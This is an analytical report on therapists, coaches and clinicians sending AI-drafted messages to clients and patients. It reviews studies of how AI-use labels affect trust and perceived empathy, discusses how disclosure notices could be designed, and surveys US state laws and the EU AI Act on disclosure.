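Koko's volunteers were anonymous strangers, so their messages drew on no existing relationship, whereas a therapist's client has a particular person in mind. In September 2025 MIT Technology Review reported on clients who had discovered that their therapists were using ChatGPT. One saw their own words going into the chatbot when the therapist accidentally shared a screen during a video session. Another had written about the death of a pet and received condolences with part of the chatbot exchange still at the top, which introduced the condolences as a more human and heartfelt version.

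The leftover line showed the client that the therapist had asked software to make the message sound human and had then not read it carefully enough to remove the line. The client said this had affected their trust in the therapist, though the condolences may have been well phrased and sincere. If that trust helps make therapy work, the message did harm that no one reviewing its content would have predicted.

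These cases came to light through slips, so they don't show how common the practice is or how clients would have reacted to being told beforehand. Experiments with AI labels address the second question. A therapist who says at the outset "I sometimes use software to help me word emails" gives the client a chance to object before receiving one.

BetterHelp, a large online therapy platform, told MIT Technology Review that its therapists may not disclose members' personal or health information to outside AI systems, or use AI to write messages if doing so could identify someone. The policy protects privacy, but as worded it seems to let a therapist ask a chatbot for a few lines of general sympathy on the loss of a pet. The resulting message could still hurt the client, even though the request would reveal nothing about them.

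### Client text in a general chatbot

A therapist who submits a client's message to a general chatbot has disclosed it, even if the therapist discards the draft. Therapy messages also tend to contain other people's secrets, such as a partner's affair or a brother's drinking, and those people have not agreed to the disclosure.

Text can identify people even after their names are deleted. "My brother, who coaches the under-12s, relapsed the week after the regional final" contains no name, but plenty of people in the town could identify him. Removing the identifying details often removes what a draft needs to sound as though the therapist had listened. A therapist can instead ask for help with a general problem, such as how to acknowledge a relapse without sounding disappointed, and then write the message themselves.

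Organisations can also keep the text on computers they control. The German counselling system ran a fairly small open model on the project's own servers, which may have reduced accuracy. Counsellors reported information in its output "with no basis in the message content", and comments on the tool that mapped a client's family and friends were 14 to 1 against, often because it gave people the wrong roles. Steigerwald and colleagues call for more robust models and better processing, so a newer model on the same servers might do better. Contracts are another safeguard. Omada Health, an American company that coaches people with chronic diseases, says it does not share personal information with language model developers for their own purposes, and that vendors who handle members' data must follow American health privacy law.

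The *2025 Shared AI Charter for UK Counselling and Psychotherapy Organisations* commits its signatories to putting clients' wellbeing first and upholding data protection. But a therapist in private practice has no IT department to turn the data protection principle into settings and contracts, and may not know which version of a chatbot retains what they type.

### The case for drafting

The strongest evidence for help with writing is that weak and inexperienced writers gained most from HAILEY. Some good therapists write badly, and a client may read coldness into a curt two-line email from one of them. A drafting tool could bring the message closer to what the therapist would have said in person, so that it reflected the therapist's attitude more accurately than the therapist's own wording. This extrapolates from untrained volunteers, who presumably had more to learn about expressing empathy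 than therapists do.

Therapists working in a second language might benefit too. The customer service assistant described earlier made agents' English more fluent, particularly for agents outside the United States. An awkward idiom could matter more to a client in distress than to someone with a payroll problem. However, a tool that corrects the therapist's own sentences would provide much of this benefit without composing the message.

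Waits for mental health care in the United States average five to six weeks, according to Wilbourne (2025), in *AI-Enabled, Text-Based Health Coaching and Navigation for Employees to Support Health Outcomes*, and people who wait often get worse. Drafting tools could shorten waiting lists by freeing therapists to see more clients, but only to the extent that they save time on messages. Suppose a therapist spends 25 hours a week in sessions and five on messages. Cutting message time by a fifth would free one hour, enough for one more weekly client. The hospital pilots often found no time savings. The gain could be larger in services that work entirely by text, where writing takes up most of the day.

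The type of message also matters. Hardly any clients see an email about moving an appointment as a sign of personal care, and in many practices a receptionist would have written it. A therapist could use drafts for scheduling, invoices and exercise instructions, and write personally when a client reports a death or a relapse. But a client may raise both kinds of subject in one message, such as "Can we move Thursday? The funeral is that morning", so a person needs to notice which part matters.

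### Coaching

Coaches help people to reach goals such as losing weight or managing staff better. KFF Health News' *Health Care Startups Turn to ‘Coaches’ to Help Patients Cope* quotes an observer who says coaches do most of the work at many health start-ups, and also reports doubts about whether the model is just a source of cheap labour. The relationship with the coach is part of what the companies sell. Noom's *What types of questions can my coaching team answer* (2024) tells users of the weight-loss app that individual coaches give "more human and personalized responses" and build a relationship over time.

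There is little evidence on AI drafts that human coaches send. Some of the better-documented systems suggest what a coach should do and leave the wording to the coach. For the others, it is unclear whether the AI or the coach writes the messages. Noom has said that its AI assistant, Welli, will give coaches more time by "streamlining responses" to health questions, which could mean drafting messages for coaches or answering users directly.

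Omada's experience is the most informative, although most of it predates generative AI and the account is the company's own. From about 2015, its software assigned coaches one task at a time, specifying what to message and when, and the company judged coaches partly on whether they complied. Omada Health (2024) reports modest improvements in results, including weight loss, over about three years. But some coaches felt they were serving the algorithm, and this friction helped stop the system from growing. Omada then redesigned it to offer several suggestions at once, along with a "none of the above" option.

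That option matters for drafting too. If an employer counts how many drafts a coach accepts, the coach has a reason to send one that doesn't fit the client, and the client can't tell that the message reflects a target. Omada also found its coaches 10 per cent more effective than automated nudges at bringing back members who had drifted away. This is a small margin, though the company offers it as proof of the human touch, and it might shrink if members suspected that the coach's messages were automated too.

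Sibly, a text coaching service that employers buy for their staff, uses AI to detect topics and suggest next steps to its coaches. Several coaches share each client and all reply as "Sibly", so the client is not led to expect one person's attention. In the company's own study of 30 people, the number reporting severe distress fell from 10 to 2 after at least four conversations. The study had no comparison group, and people often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. The study also cannot separate the effect of the AI's suggestions from that of the coaching itself, which was provided by people with 240 hours of training.

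There are more studies of automated coaches, but in these no human sends the messages. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 68 per cent of 632 participants preferred an AI system's messages about exercise to those of human experts. *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* compared ChatGPT's weight-loss messages with a coach's, but both sets were written for hypothetical participants. These results suggest that a coach could get usable text from a model, but they can't show how a client of six months would feel on learning that a model had drafted the coach's encouragement.

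All of these examples concern health. In executive coaching, the client's employer often pays, which makes confidentiality more delicate. A manager who tells a coach about plans to resign or a conflict with the chief executive would have particular reason to ask whether the employer owns the coach's software and who can read what goes into it.

### Coaching standards without a licence

The International Coaching Federation (ICF), the main professional body for coaches, has issued two sets of rules that are easy to confuse. Its *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) is for developers of applications with coaching features. A companion list of questions covers disclosure of AI, the limits of the system and consent to AI coaching. These questions fit a chatbot coach better than a human coach who pastes in an AI draft.

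The ICF's code of ethics applies to the human coach. The 2025 version requires coaches to disclose their use of AI and protect clients' interests, according to *What's new in the 2025 ICF Code of Ethics*, a summary by Erickson, a coaching school. The ICF has also published guidelines on acceptable AI use and client protection, but only members can read them, so a client can't easily check a coach's conduct against them. Reid reports in *ICF AI Guidelines and Client Protection* that the guidelines recommend keeping client data in "sequestered" models, which do not send it to outside servers. Reid develops coaching software that works this way and so has an interest in the recommendation.

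A therapist who breaks a licensing board's rules can lose the right to practise. Coaches generally need no licence, so a coach who leaves the ICF, or never joined, can keep working. In practice, many clients therefore have only the platform's promises to protect them. Omada says it will always tell members when they are "directly interacting" with generative AI. That promise arguably doesn't cover a message that AI drafted and a coach sent.

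Coaches' lack of clinical training also weakens their review of drafts. Under Noom's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' policies, its coaches are not licensed medical professionals and cannot advise on diagnosis or treatment. Unless someone builds in the same limit, a language model asked about nausea on a weight-loss drug may draft confidently worded advice on managing side effects. Unlike a doctor, a coach may be unable to judge whether that advice is right. The safest edit would then be to delete it and refer the client to someone who can.

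## How recipients respond when told that AI helped

People usually rate a message somewhat lower when they believe that AI wrote or helped to write it, even if they prefer the AI's text when they don't know its source. The drop seems to be larger for messages meant to comfort someone than for ordinary medical replies.

### The Duke experiment

The most directly relevant study is *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), from Duke University's health system in North Carolina. It surveyed a volunteer panel made up almost entirely of current and former patients, and 1,455 of the panel's 2,511 members responded. Over three weeks in late 2023, they received three invented exchanges: a request for a medication refill, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that showed a possible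 cancer.

The researchers varied the author and the label separately. Doctors wrote one set of replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other, which doctors checked and barely changed. The researchers then presented the replies as written by a human, as written by AI, or with no label. Because some labels were false, they could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

On five-point scales, the AI's replies scored higher than the doctors' by 0.30 points for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for respondents felt. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.22) and by 0.09 compared with no label. More than 75 per cent of ratings were favourable for each author and each label. The lowest share by author was 75.6 per cent, for the doctors' replies, and the lowest by label was 78 per cent,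 for replies with an AI label.

A hospital deciding whether to label its AI drafts needs to compare a labelled AI reply with an unlabelled reply from a doctor. The label's effect did not depend significantly on whether the AI or a doctor wrote the reply, so the effects of text and label can be added, and the labelled AI reply would score about 0.21 points higher. But the AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and a clinician who cuts a draft heavily may lose that advantage.

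The seriousness of the topic made no significant difference to how much respondents minded AI, although Cavalier and colleagues had expected patients to mind it less in routine messages. This is possibly because an invented scan isn't frightening. Respondents had nothing at stake and no relationship with the sender. A patient who has known a doctor for ten years might trust the doctor's review and ignore the label, or might feel let down by it, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Respondents were also older, more educated and more often white than the panel members who didn't answer.

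### Experiments that found larger penalties

The penalty was larger when people wrote about their own troubles. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a complex situation they were facing, then gave each a reply from Bing Chat or another participant, with a true or false label saying which had written it. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page that reruns the analysis on data from 455 people, shows that the AI's replies made people feel more heard by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, while an AI label made them feel less heard by 0.68 points.

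The two effects roughly cancel out, Wakslak points out in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*. When replies were labeled accurately, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. But the humans who wrote the replies had no training, so a good therapist might have done better than both they and the AI did.

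In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants received replies written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written the replies. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated one of the studies with a newer model and found a somewhat larger effect.

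These labels credited the whole message to one author, but a message drafted by AI and sent by a professional has two. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that readers rated advice labelled "human + AI" as less empathic and less reliable than advice labelled "human". The penalty was about the same as for advice labelled "AI". In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found a penalty for both AI-written and AI-assisted messages.

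Results from 2026 are mixed. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI created more closeness than humans did, but only when it was labelled as human (*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*). Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found no significant label effect in a first experiment on relationship advice, with 641 people (*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*). In a second experiment, with 500 people and a reminder of the label on every page, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality and of emotional empathy (how far the author seemed to share the reader's feelings).

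The results that Festor and colleagues present as a challenge to the earlier studies conflict with them less than it seems. Festor and colleagues counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.01, so the label's effect on overall quality in the first experiment (p = 0.038) did not count, though it would have under the usual threshold of 0.05. Average ratings were also lower under the AI label than under the human label on all four measures, for both AI and human texts.

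The table compares the penalties using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two average ratings by the typical spread of ratings. The Duke figure is an estimate based on the shares of favourable ratings and the assumption that satisfaction follows a bell curve.

| Study | People | Rating | Label compared with a human label | Penalty (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | 1,455 | Satisfaction with a medical reply | AI | About 0.14 |
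| Reis and colleagues, first study | 1,050 | Empathy of medical advice | AI | 0.27 |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | 1,050 | Empathy of medical advice | Human + AI | 0.26 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | Quality of relationship advice | AI | 0.26 |
| Rubin and colleagues, Study 1a | 725 | Empathy of a personal reply | AI | 0.34 |
| Zhao | 272 | Empathy of a personal reply | AI | 0.47 |
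| Yin and colleagues | 455 | Feeling heard | AI | 0.49 |

The three largest penalties come from experiments in which people received replies about their own lives. Within studies, too, the label affects ratings of the sender most. In Yin and colleagues' data, it lowered people's sense of connection to the responder by 0.93 points, but their rating of how accurately the reply captured what they had said by only 0.32. In the study by Reis and colleagues, it didn't change how easy people found the advice to understand, but it made the advice seem less reliable. A label on a message about test results will therefore probably lower ratings less than one on a therapist's condolences.

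### How well people recognise AI text

Recipients who see no label may still suspect that AI was involved. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by chat. The researchers randomly gave some of them Google's suggested replies, which made up about 14 per cent of all messages. Participants felt closer to partners who used more suggestions and rated them as more cooperative. But they felt less close to partners they believed were using more suggestions, and rated them as less cooperative.

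These beliefs were mostly wrong. Their correlation with actual use was 0.22, so actual use explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in suspicion. Hohenstein and colleagues note that the link between suspicion and low ratings is only a correlation. Partners might have seemed machine-like because they were cold or evasive. The same caution applies to a finding by Rubin and colleagues that people saw less empathy in supposedly human replies when they suspected AI had helped. Zhao's smaller replication found no significant effect of suspicion.

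People are also poor at recognising AI-written medical replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a survey in which 392 members of the public identified the author correctly about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a urology study, five volunteers were right 59 per cent of the time. In a third study, patient advisers could not tell whether AI or a human had written 76 per cent of the messages. All three studies used versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and replies from newer models may be harder to recognise. Drafts that a clinician has edited are harder still to classify, because the AI and the clinician both wrote them.

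Because recipients are poor at recognising AI drafts and professionals use them for only a minority of messages, most suspicion would fall on professionals who wrote their own. If 20 of every 100 replies start from an AI draft and patients judge 65 per cent of each kind correctly, they would suspect 13 of the 20 drafted replies and 28 of the 80 that clinicians wrote themselves. About two thirds of their suspicions would be false. Reliable labels could protect those clinicians, because a missing label would indicate that the reply did not start from an AI draft.

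### Telling and being found out

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, studied how disclosing AI use affects trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosure lowered trust in all 13 experiments, which involved more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

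Being exposed by someone else cost even more trust. For a sender who cares only about trust, the choice depends on the chance of discovery:

telling costs less if: chance of discovery > trust lost by telling ÷ trust lost by exposure

Ober gives no figure for how much trust falls when hidden AI use is exposed. If disclosure lowered trust by 16 per cent and exposure lowered it by 32 per cent, hiding AI use would reduce trust less on average whenever the chance of discovery was below one half. An individual doctor might be tempted to hide it, since few patients will find out about any one message. The odds are different for a hospital, because a single news report about its drafting tool could make every patient wonder about past messages. In therapy, a slip such as the leftover chatbot text in the condolence message is enough to expose AI use.

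The calculation also includes only the sender's interest in keeping trust. A patient may want to know how a message was written even if they would never otherwise have found out. The people in these experiments who didn't mention AI may have kept more trust because readers assumed they had done the work themselves. If so, some of the trust that senders appear to lose by being honest is credit they hadn't earned.

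### The San Diego label

UC San Diego Health has told patients about its AI drafts since its pilot began in 2023. According to *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review, the label reads "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. Some members of the health system's AI governance committee questioned whether patients needed the label, since clinicians already use other shortcuts and mentioning AI might worry people. The committee decided that transparency was necessary.

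The wording is accurate for a wide range of messages, but patients can't tell from it which part the software wrote. The physician who answered the question about knee and elbow pain replaced nearly all the medical content of the draft, yet the reply carried the same line as one that a physician had barely edited. The line is also added automatically, so it is true only if the physician reviews and edits the draft.

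*A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025), an account from San Diego, reports that hundreds of other institutions have since adopted the tool without clear guidelines on telling patients. It calls for national guidelines, created with help from professional organisations. Without a common rule, someone who uses two hospitals might wrongly conclude that the one without labels doesn't use AI. A common rule would also help professionals who disclose their use of AI, because under a voluntary policy recipients may trust them less than colleagues who say nothing.

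### Arguments for and against telling recipients

The main argument for disclosure is autonomy. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know the source of information about their care, and that hiding it worsens an existing imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. The Duke respondents rated unlabelled replies about the same as those labelled as human-written, which may mean that they assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, not disclosing AI help leaves many patients with a false belief, which is a reason to disclose it even though doctors don't announce when they use a template or when a nurse drafts a letter.

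Disclosure also lets recipients decide how much to rely on a message. A patient who reads "I've looked at your results and there's nothing to worry about" may want to know whether the doctor reached that conclusion or approved one drafted by AI. This matters more if the patient is about to cancel an appointment because of the message.

A third argument is that recipients could help catch errors. A patient knows which tablets they actually take and whether they have had a fall, and the record may be wrong about both. If they know that software wrote the first draft, they might question an unfamiliar drug name instead of assuming that the doctor changed the prescription.

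There is little evidence that labels make people better at spotting errors. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), an experiment with 4,976 people, the label made both true and false news headlines seem less accurate. Patients who reacted the same way would doubt good advice along with bad. Festor and colleagues, summarising a study by Reis and colleagues, report that people were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed AI had even partly written it. That reluctance could hurt a patient whose message correctly says to go to hospital. Researchers could test the argument for labels properly by planting errors in some messages and checking whether a label helps patients find them without making them distrust the rest.

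Critics of disclosure worry that it will alarm people needlessly. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's argument that a bare notice will mean little to patients, while a full account of the technology and its risks may overwhelm them. The small penalty for disclosure at Duke suggests that a brief notice alarms few people, at least in a survey.

Patients who see the same label under every message for a year will probably stop reading it, and this may be a bigger problem. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, 288 of 931 participants could not correctly recall their instructions, which included what the researchers had told them about authorship. They had seen that information three times within about nine minutes.

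A notice can also shift blame to the reader. "AI may make mistakes, so check important information" leaves patients to do the professional's job, which they usually don't know enough to do. San Diego's wording avoids this by naming the person who reviewed the message.

On balance, the case for telling patients that AI helped write ordinary medical messages is stronger than the case against, because the measured downside is small and not telling them probably misleads them. Cavalier and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The downside is likely to be larger for a message of comfort, but that is a better reason for the professional to write the message personally than to hide AI's help.

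### Designing a notice

An organisation can tell recipients about its use of AI either once at the start or in each AI-assisted message. A notice at the start gives people a chance to object before anyone drafts a reply to them, but they may forget it, and it doesn't identify which later messages involved AI. A line in each message does identify them, but it is repetitive. The two work well together, with a fuller explanation when a patient joins the portal or a client starts therapy, then a few words in each AI-assisted message.

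In the Duke study, 893 respondents also ranked five possible notices. The shortest was the most popular, with 33 per cent of first choices: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke is adopting it, but it doesn't mention AI, and "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker. The team wrote all five versions to make patients comfortable, so this one may be popular partly because it reveals so little. Asking patients what they think each version means would be a useful second test.

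A notice is more accurate when it states what the human did. Altay and Gilardi found that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything, which is false for a reviewed draft. Hospitals probably can't remove the penalty with this wording, though, given how readers responded to the "human + AI" label.

A hospital must also decide how much AI text should trigger the notice. Labelling every reply that starts from a draft is easy to automate, but in Groningen more than half of such replies kept less than a tenth of the draft. A threshold based on the share of words would exempt those replies, but it could also exempt a reply in which the doctor rewrote everything except "You can safely wait until Monday." A better rule would be to label any message that keeps the draft's advice, facts or statements about the sender's feelings, and to ignore greetings and corrected spelling. That would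 be harder to automate than a word count, so the clinician might have to confirm whether a message needs the label.

Finally, recipients could have a way to ask for a reply written without AI. Cavalier and colleagues suggest letting each patient choose whether to be told about AI, which they consider ethically reasonable but hard to implement. Letting patients choose whether clinicians use AI for their messages would go further. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose between a human's reply and an AI's, with truthful labels. Participants chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox*. People who chose AI replies rated them higher than people who chose human replies rated theirs.

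Honouring patients' requests to opt out of AI drafts need not take much work. Clinicians in the early American pilots wrote most of their replies without the draft, so the software would only have to stop producing drafts for the patients who opted out. Patients would have a real choice only if opting out didn't send their messages to the back of the queue.

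## What law and professional codes require people to be told

A professional who reviews an AI draft and sends it usually has no legal duty to tell the recipient that AI helped. Legislators wrote most AI disclosure laws for chatbots, and California's law on AI-written patient messages exempts any message that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed. But Texas requires disclosure of some medical uses of AI even when a doctor has checked the output. Illinois and Nevada restrict what therapists may use AI for, whether or not the client knows.

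### California's notice and the review exemption

California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024). Each message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of an email and throughout an online chat (Fox Rothschild, *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities*, 2024). Messages about scheduling or billing need no notice (Morgan Lewis, *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers*, 2024). The law doesn't seem to cover a psychologist who practises alone, since the only individual practices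 it lists are physicians' offices.

The clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The statute doesn't define those words. It sets no minimum time, and it doesn't require the provider to check the medical record, change anything or keep evidence of the review.

Suppose a patient asks about a blood test and the software drafts this reply: "Your potassium is slightly high. Please stop your supplement and repeat the test in two weeks." If the software sends it automatically, the clinic must add the disclaimer and the contact instructions.

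If a doctor glances at a draft for four seconds and clicks send, the clinic will probably count the draft as reviewed and leave off the notice. A regulator could argue that a glance isn't a review, but would need evidence of what the doctor did in those four seconds.

A more careful doctor might open the record, see that the patient has kidney disease, and change "in two weeks" to "tomorrow". That message needs no notice either. Both patients receive a message with a doctor's name and no mention of AI, and neither can tell how much the doctor checked it.

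The exemption depends on whether the reviewer is licensed, however careful the review. If an unlicensed office assistant confirms the advice with the doctor by phone and corrects the draft, the message still needs the notice unless the doctor also reads it. This matters because office staff answer many portal messages.

California exempts clinics from telling patients that AI drafted a message if a doctor reviews it. The argument for the exemption is that it gives clinics a reason to pay for that review instead of leaving patients to find mistakes themselves. But the law doesn't define how careful the review must be, so a cursory one qualifies as readily as a thorough one, and even careful reviewers miss errors.

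Violations are also hard to detect. A patient who sees no notice can't tell whether a doctor reviewed the message or the clinic ignored the rule, so the patient has little reason to complain. According to LexBlog, the state's two medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, and licensed facilities and clinics face enforcement under the state's health code. UC San Diego Health labels its AI-assisted replies even though AB 3030 doesn't require a notice on them, since its physicians review the drafts.

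AB 3030 remains in force. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (August 2026) lists the notice requirement as existing law, as does the official digest of a related act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026.

### A new California law on clinical judgement

That act, AB 1979, comes closer to regulating the review itself. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires clinics and health facilities to take reasonable steps so that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars them from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year, so clinics will probably have to comply from January 2027.

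The duty applies to AI that produces a recommendation or analysis to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The potassium draft arguably contains such a recommendation, since it advises stopping a supplement and specifies when to repeat the test. The act exempts communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders, so the duty would not cover a draft that only gives a patient parking information.

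An earlier, stricter version required licensed professionals to exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving clinical decisions based on AI, and required organisations to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences reports that amendments removed the second requirement and changed the first, so that employers need only take reasonable steps to preserve the professional's ability to judge. Epic opposed the bill. Opponents argued that it was too rigid and failed to distinguish AI that informs clinical decisions from AI that replaces them.

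The difference matters for a doctor with 150 messages to answer. An employer that lets doctors edit or reject every draft could claim to have preserved their ability to judge, even if they rarely have time to use it. A board could reply that an impossible workload removes that ability, but the act doesn't limit the number of messages per hour.

### What therapists may draft in Illinois

Illinois's therapy law, *Public Act 104-0054* (HB 1806), took effect on 1 August 2025. It allows licensed therapists to use AI only for administrative support and what the act calls supplementary support, and they remain fully responsible for the output. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and drafting "general communications related to therapy logistics that do not include therapeutic advice". Supplementary support includes preparing therapy notes and finding referrals, but excludes anything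 that involves therapeutic communication.

The act defines therapeutic communication as any interaction in a professional setting, including a written one, that aims to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns. Its examples include "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" in response to distress. A therapist's message of condolence to a grieving client fits this description.

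The act doesn't state whether a therapist may have AI draft such a message and then review it. On the stricter reading, they may not, even if they edit the draft carefully and the client agrees, because writing a therapeutic message is neither of the two kinds of support for which therapists may use AI.

The stricter reading fits the text better, because the law's list of specific prohibitions comes after a sentence that limits all AI use to the permitted kinds. A more lenient reading relies on the list itself. It says AI may not "directly interact with clients" in therapeutic communication, and a draft on the therapist's screen doesn't interact with anyone. It also lets AI generate therapeutic recommendations if the therapist reviews and approves them, so the legislature evidently accepted some AI-written therapeutic content. But a recommendation to the therapist is different from the words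 the client reads. A court or the state's licensing department could still adopt the lenient reading.

This distinction can apply within a single message. If a client asks to move Thursday's session because of a funeral, AI may draft "Friday at ten is free" in reply. The therapist would be safer personally writing "I'm so sorry for your loss", because that sentence offers empathy.

The consent rule applies only when a therapist uses AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed. The therapist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, then get the client's written consent. Accepting a general terms-of-use agreement doesn't count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent at any time. The act doesn't require a therapist to tell clients that AI drafted an email about parking or payment.

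The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on AI use don't bind psychiatrists as they do psychologists. The act also exempts peer support by people with lived experience of mental health conditions, which probably covers many volunteers on services like Koko. The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

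### Nevada, Utah and a California veto

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has applied since 1 July 2025 and covers psychiatrists. It prohibits providers from using AI "in connection with providing professional mental and behavioral health care directly to a patient". It allows them to use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes, but they must independently check the accuracy of AI-generated records and notes.

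The phrase "in connection with" probably covers a drafted reply to a client's account of a panic attack, because the reply is part of the care even though a person sends it. A therapist could argue that the ban applies only when the software itself deals with the patient, but the legislature could have written that more simply. Unlike Illinois, Nevada doesn't mention drafting messages about logistics, though this seems close to the scheduling and billing it permits. Nevada's act has no exception for clients who consent. A provider who breaks these rules commits unprofessional conduct and faces discipline from their licensing board. The act's civil penalties, up to $15,000, are instead for companies that offer AI therapy and people who falsely present themselves as qualified.

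Utah relies more on disclosure. HB 452 of 2025 requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which doesn't affect a message a therapist sends. SB 226, from the same year, requires people in licensed occupations to disclose generative AI in high-risk interactions, including those that provide personalised medical or mental health advice. But SB 226 defines generative AI as a system that simulates conversation with a consumer and produces its output with limited or no human oversight. That definition probably excludes a draft that a therapist reviews, which makes the exemption much the same as California's. Neither law specifies how much oversight is enough.

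California nearly adopted its own version of the Illinois act. SB 903 passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The enrolled text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have required a licensed professional's approval before AI generated therapeutic recommendations or, in most cases, communicated with clients about treatment. It would also have required consent for AI to record or transcribe sessions, but it would not have required therapists to tell clients, or get their consent, when AI drafted or helped word a message.

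### Texas and the federal government

Texas passed two relevant laws in 2025. SB 1188, in force since that September, applies to health care practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's record. They must review the AI's output and tell patients that they use AI.

A Texas doctor who sends the potassium message may therefore have to disclose the AI's role, even after rewriting half the draft, if the draft counts as a treatment recommendation based on the patient's record. A draft that only explains how to prepare for a blood test probably doesn't count. The law doesn't specify the notice's wording or placement, so a general statement when the patient registers may be enough. A patient could then know that the practice uses AI without knowing which messages it drafted.

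The second law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026. It requires a provider to give notice when AI is used in relation to a health care service or treatment, normally by the date the service begins. Despite this broad wording, the law may not cover AI-drafted messages that a doctor edits, because the required notice is that the patient is interacting with an AI system, and a patient who receives a doctor's edited reply arguably isn't. The Texas attorney general enforces both laws.

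Federal policy could weaken state rules like these. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so clinics must keep following state law unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that heads of leading AI companies met Trump in September 2026, while Newsom was considering that year's bills, and endorsed a federal approach that favours industry self-regulation. It still treats California's new laws as rules that businesses should prepare for in the coming year.

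### The European Union

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. A separate regulation postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this regulation did not change the start date of Article 50, apart from a narrow exception for older generative systems.

Three of the article's duties could matter for drafted messages. The first applies to AI systems that interact directly with people. The company that provides the system must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A drafting tool interacts with the doctor, who knows what it is, and the patient hears only from the doctor, so the duty probably doesn't cover a message that a professional reviews and sends.

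A vendor that added automatic sending to its drafting tool would probably need to build in a disclosure notice. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Commission's guidelines treat AI agents that manage correspondence as systems that interact with people, and these agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people directly, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever it might be doing so.

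The second duty requires providers of generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list an exception for systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. A spelling corrector fits this exception better than a tool that writes a whole reply. A patient reading the message wouldn't see the mark, and editing a short text may remove it. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission (2026).

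Only the third duty requires a visible label on text, and it covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't cover a private reply about someone's potassium level, because the reply isn't published. A hospital's web page about a measles outbreak would be covered, but it needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

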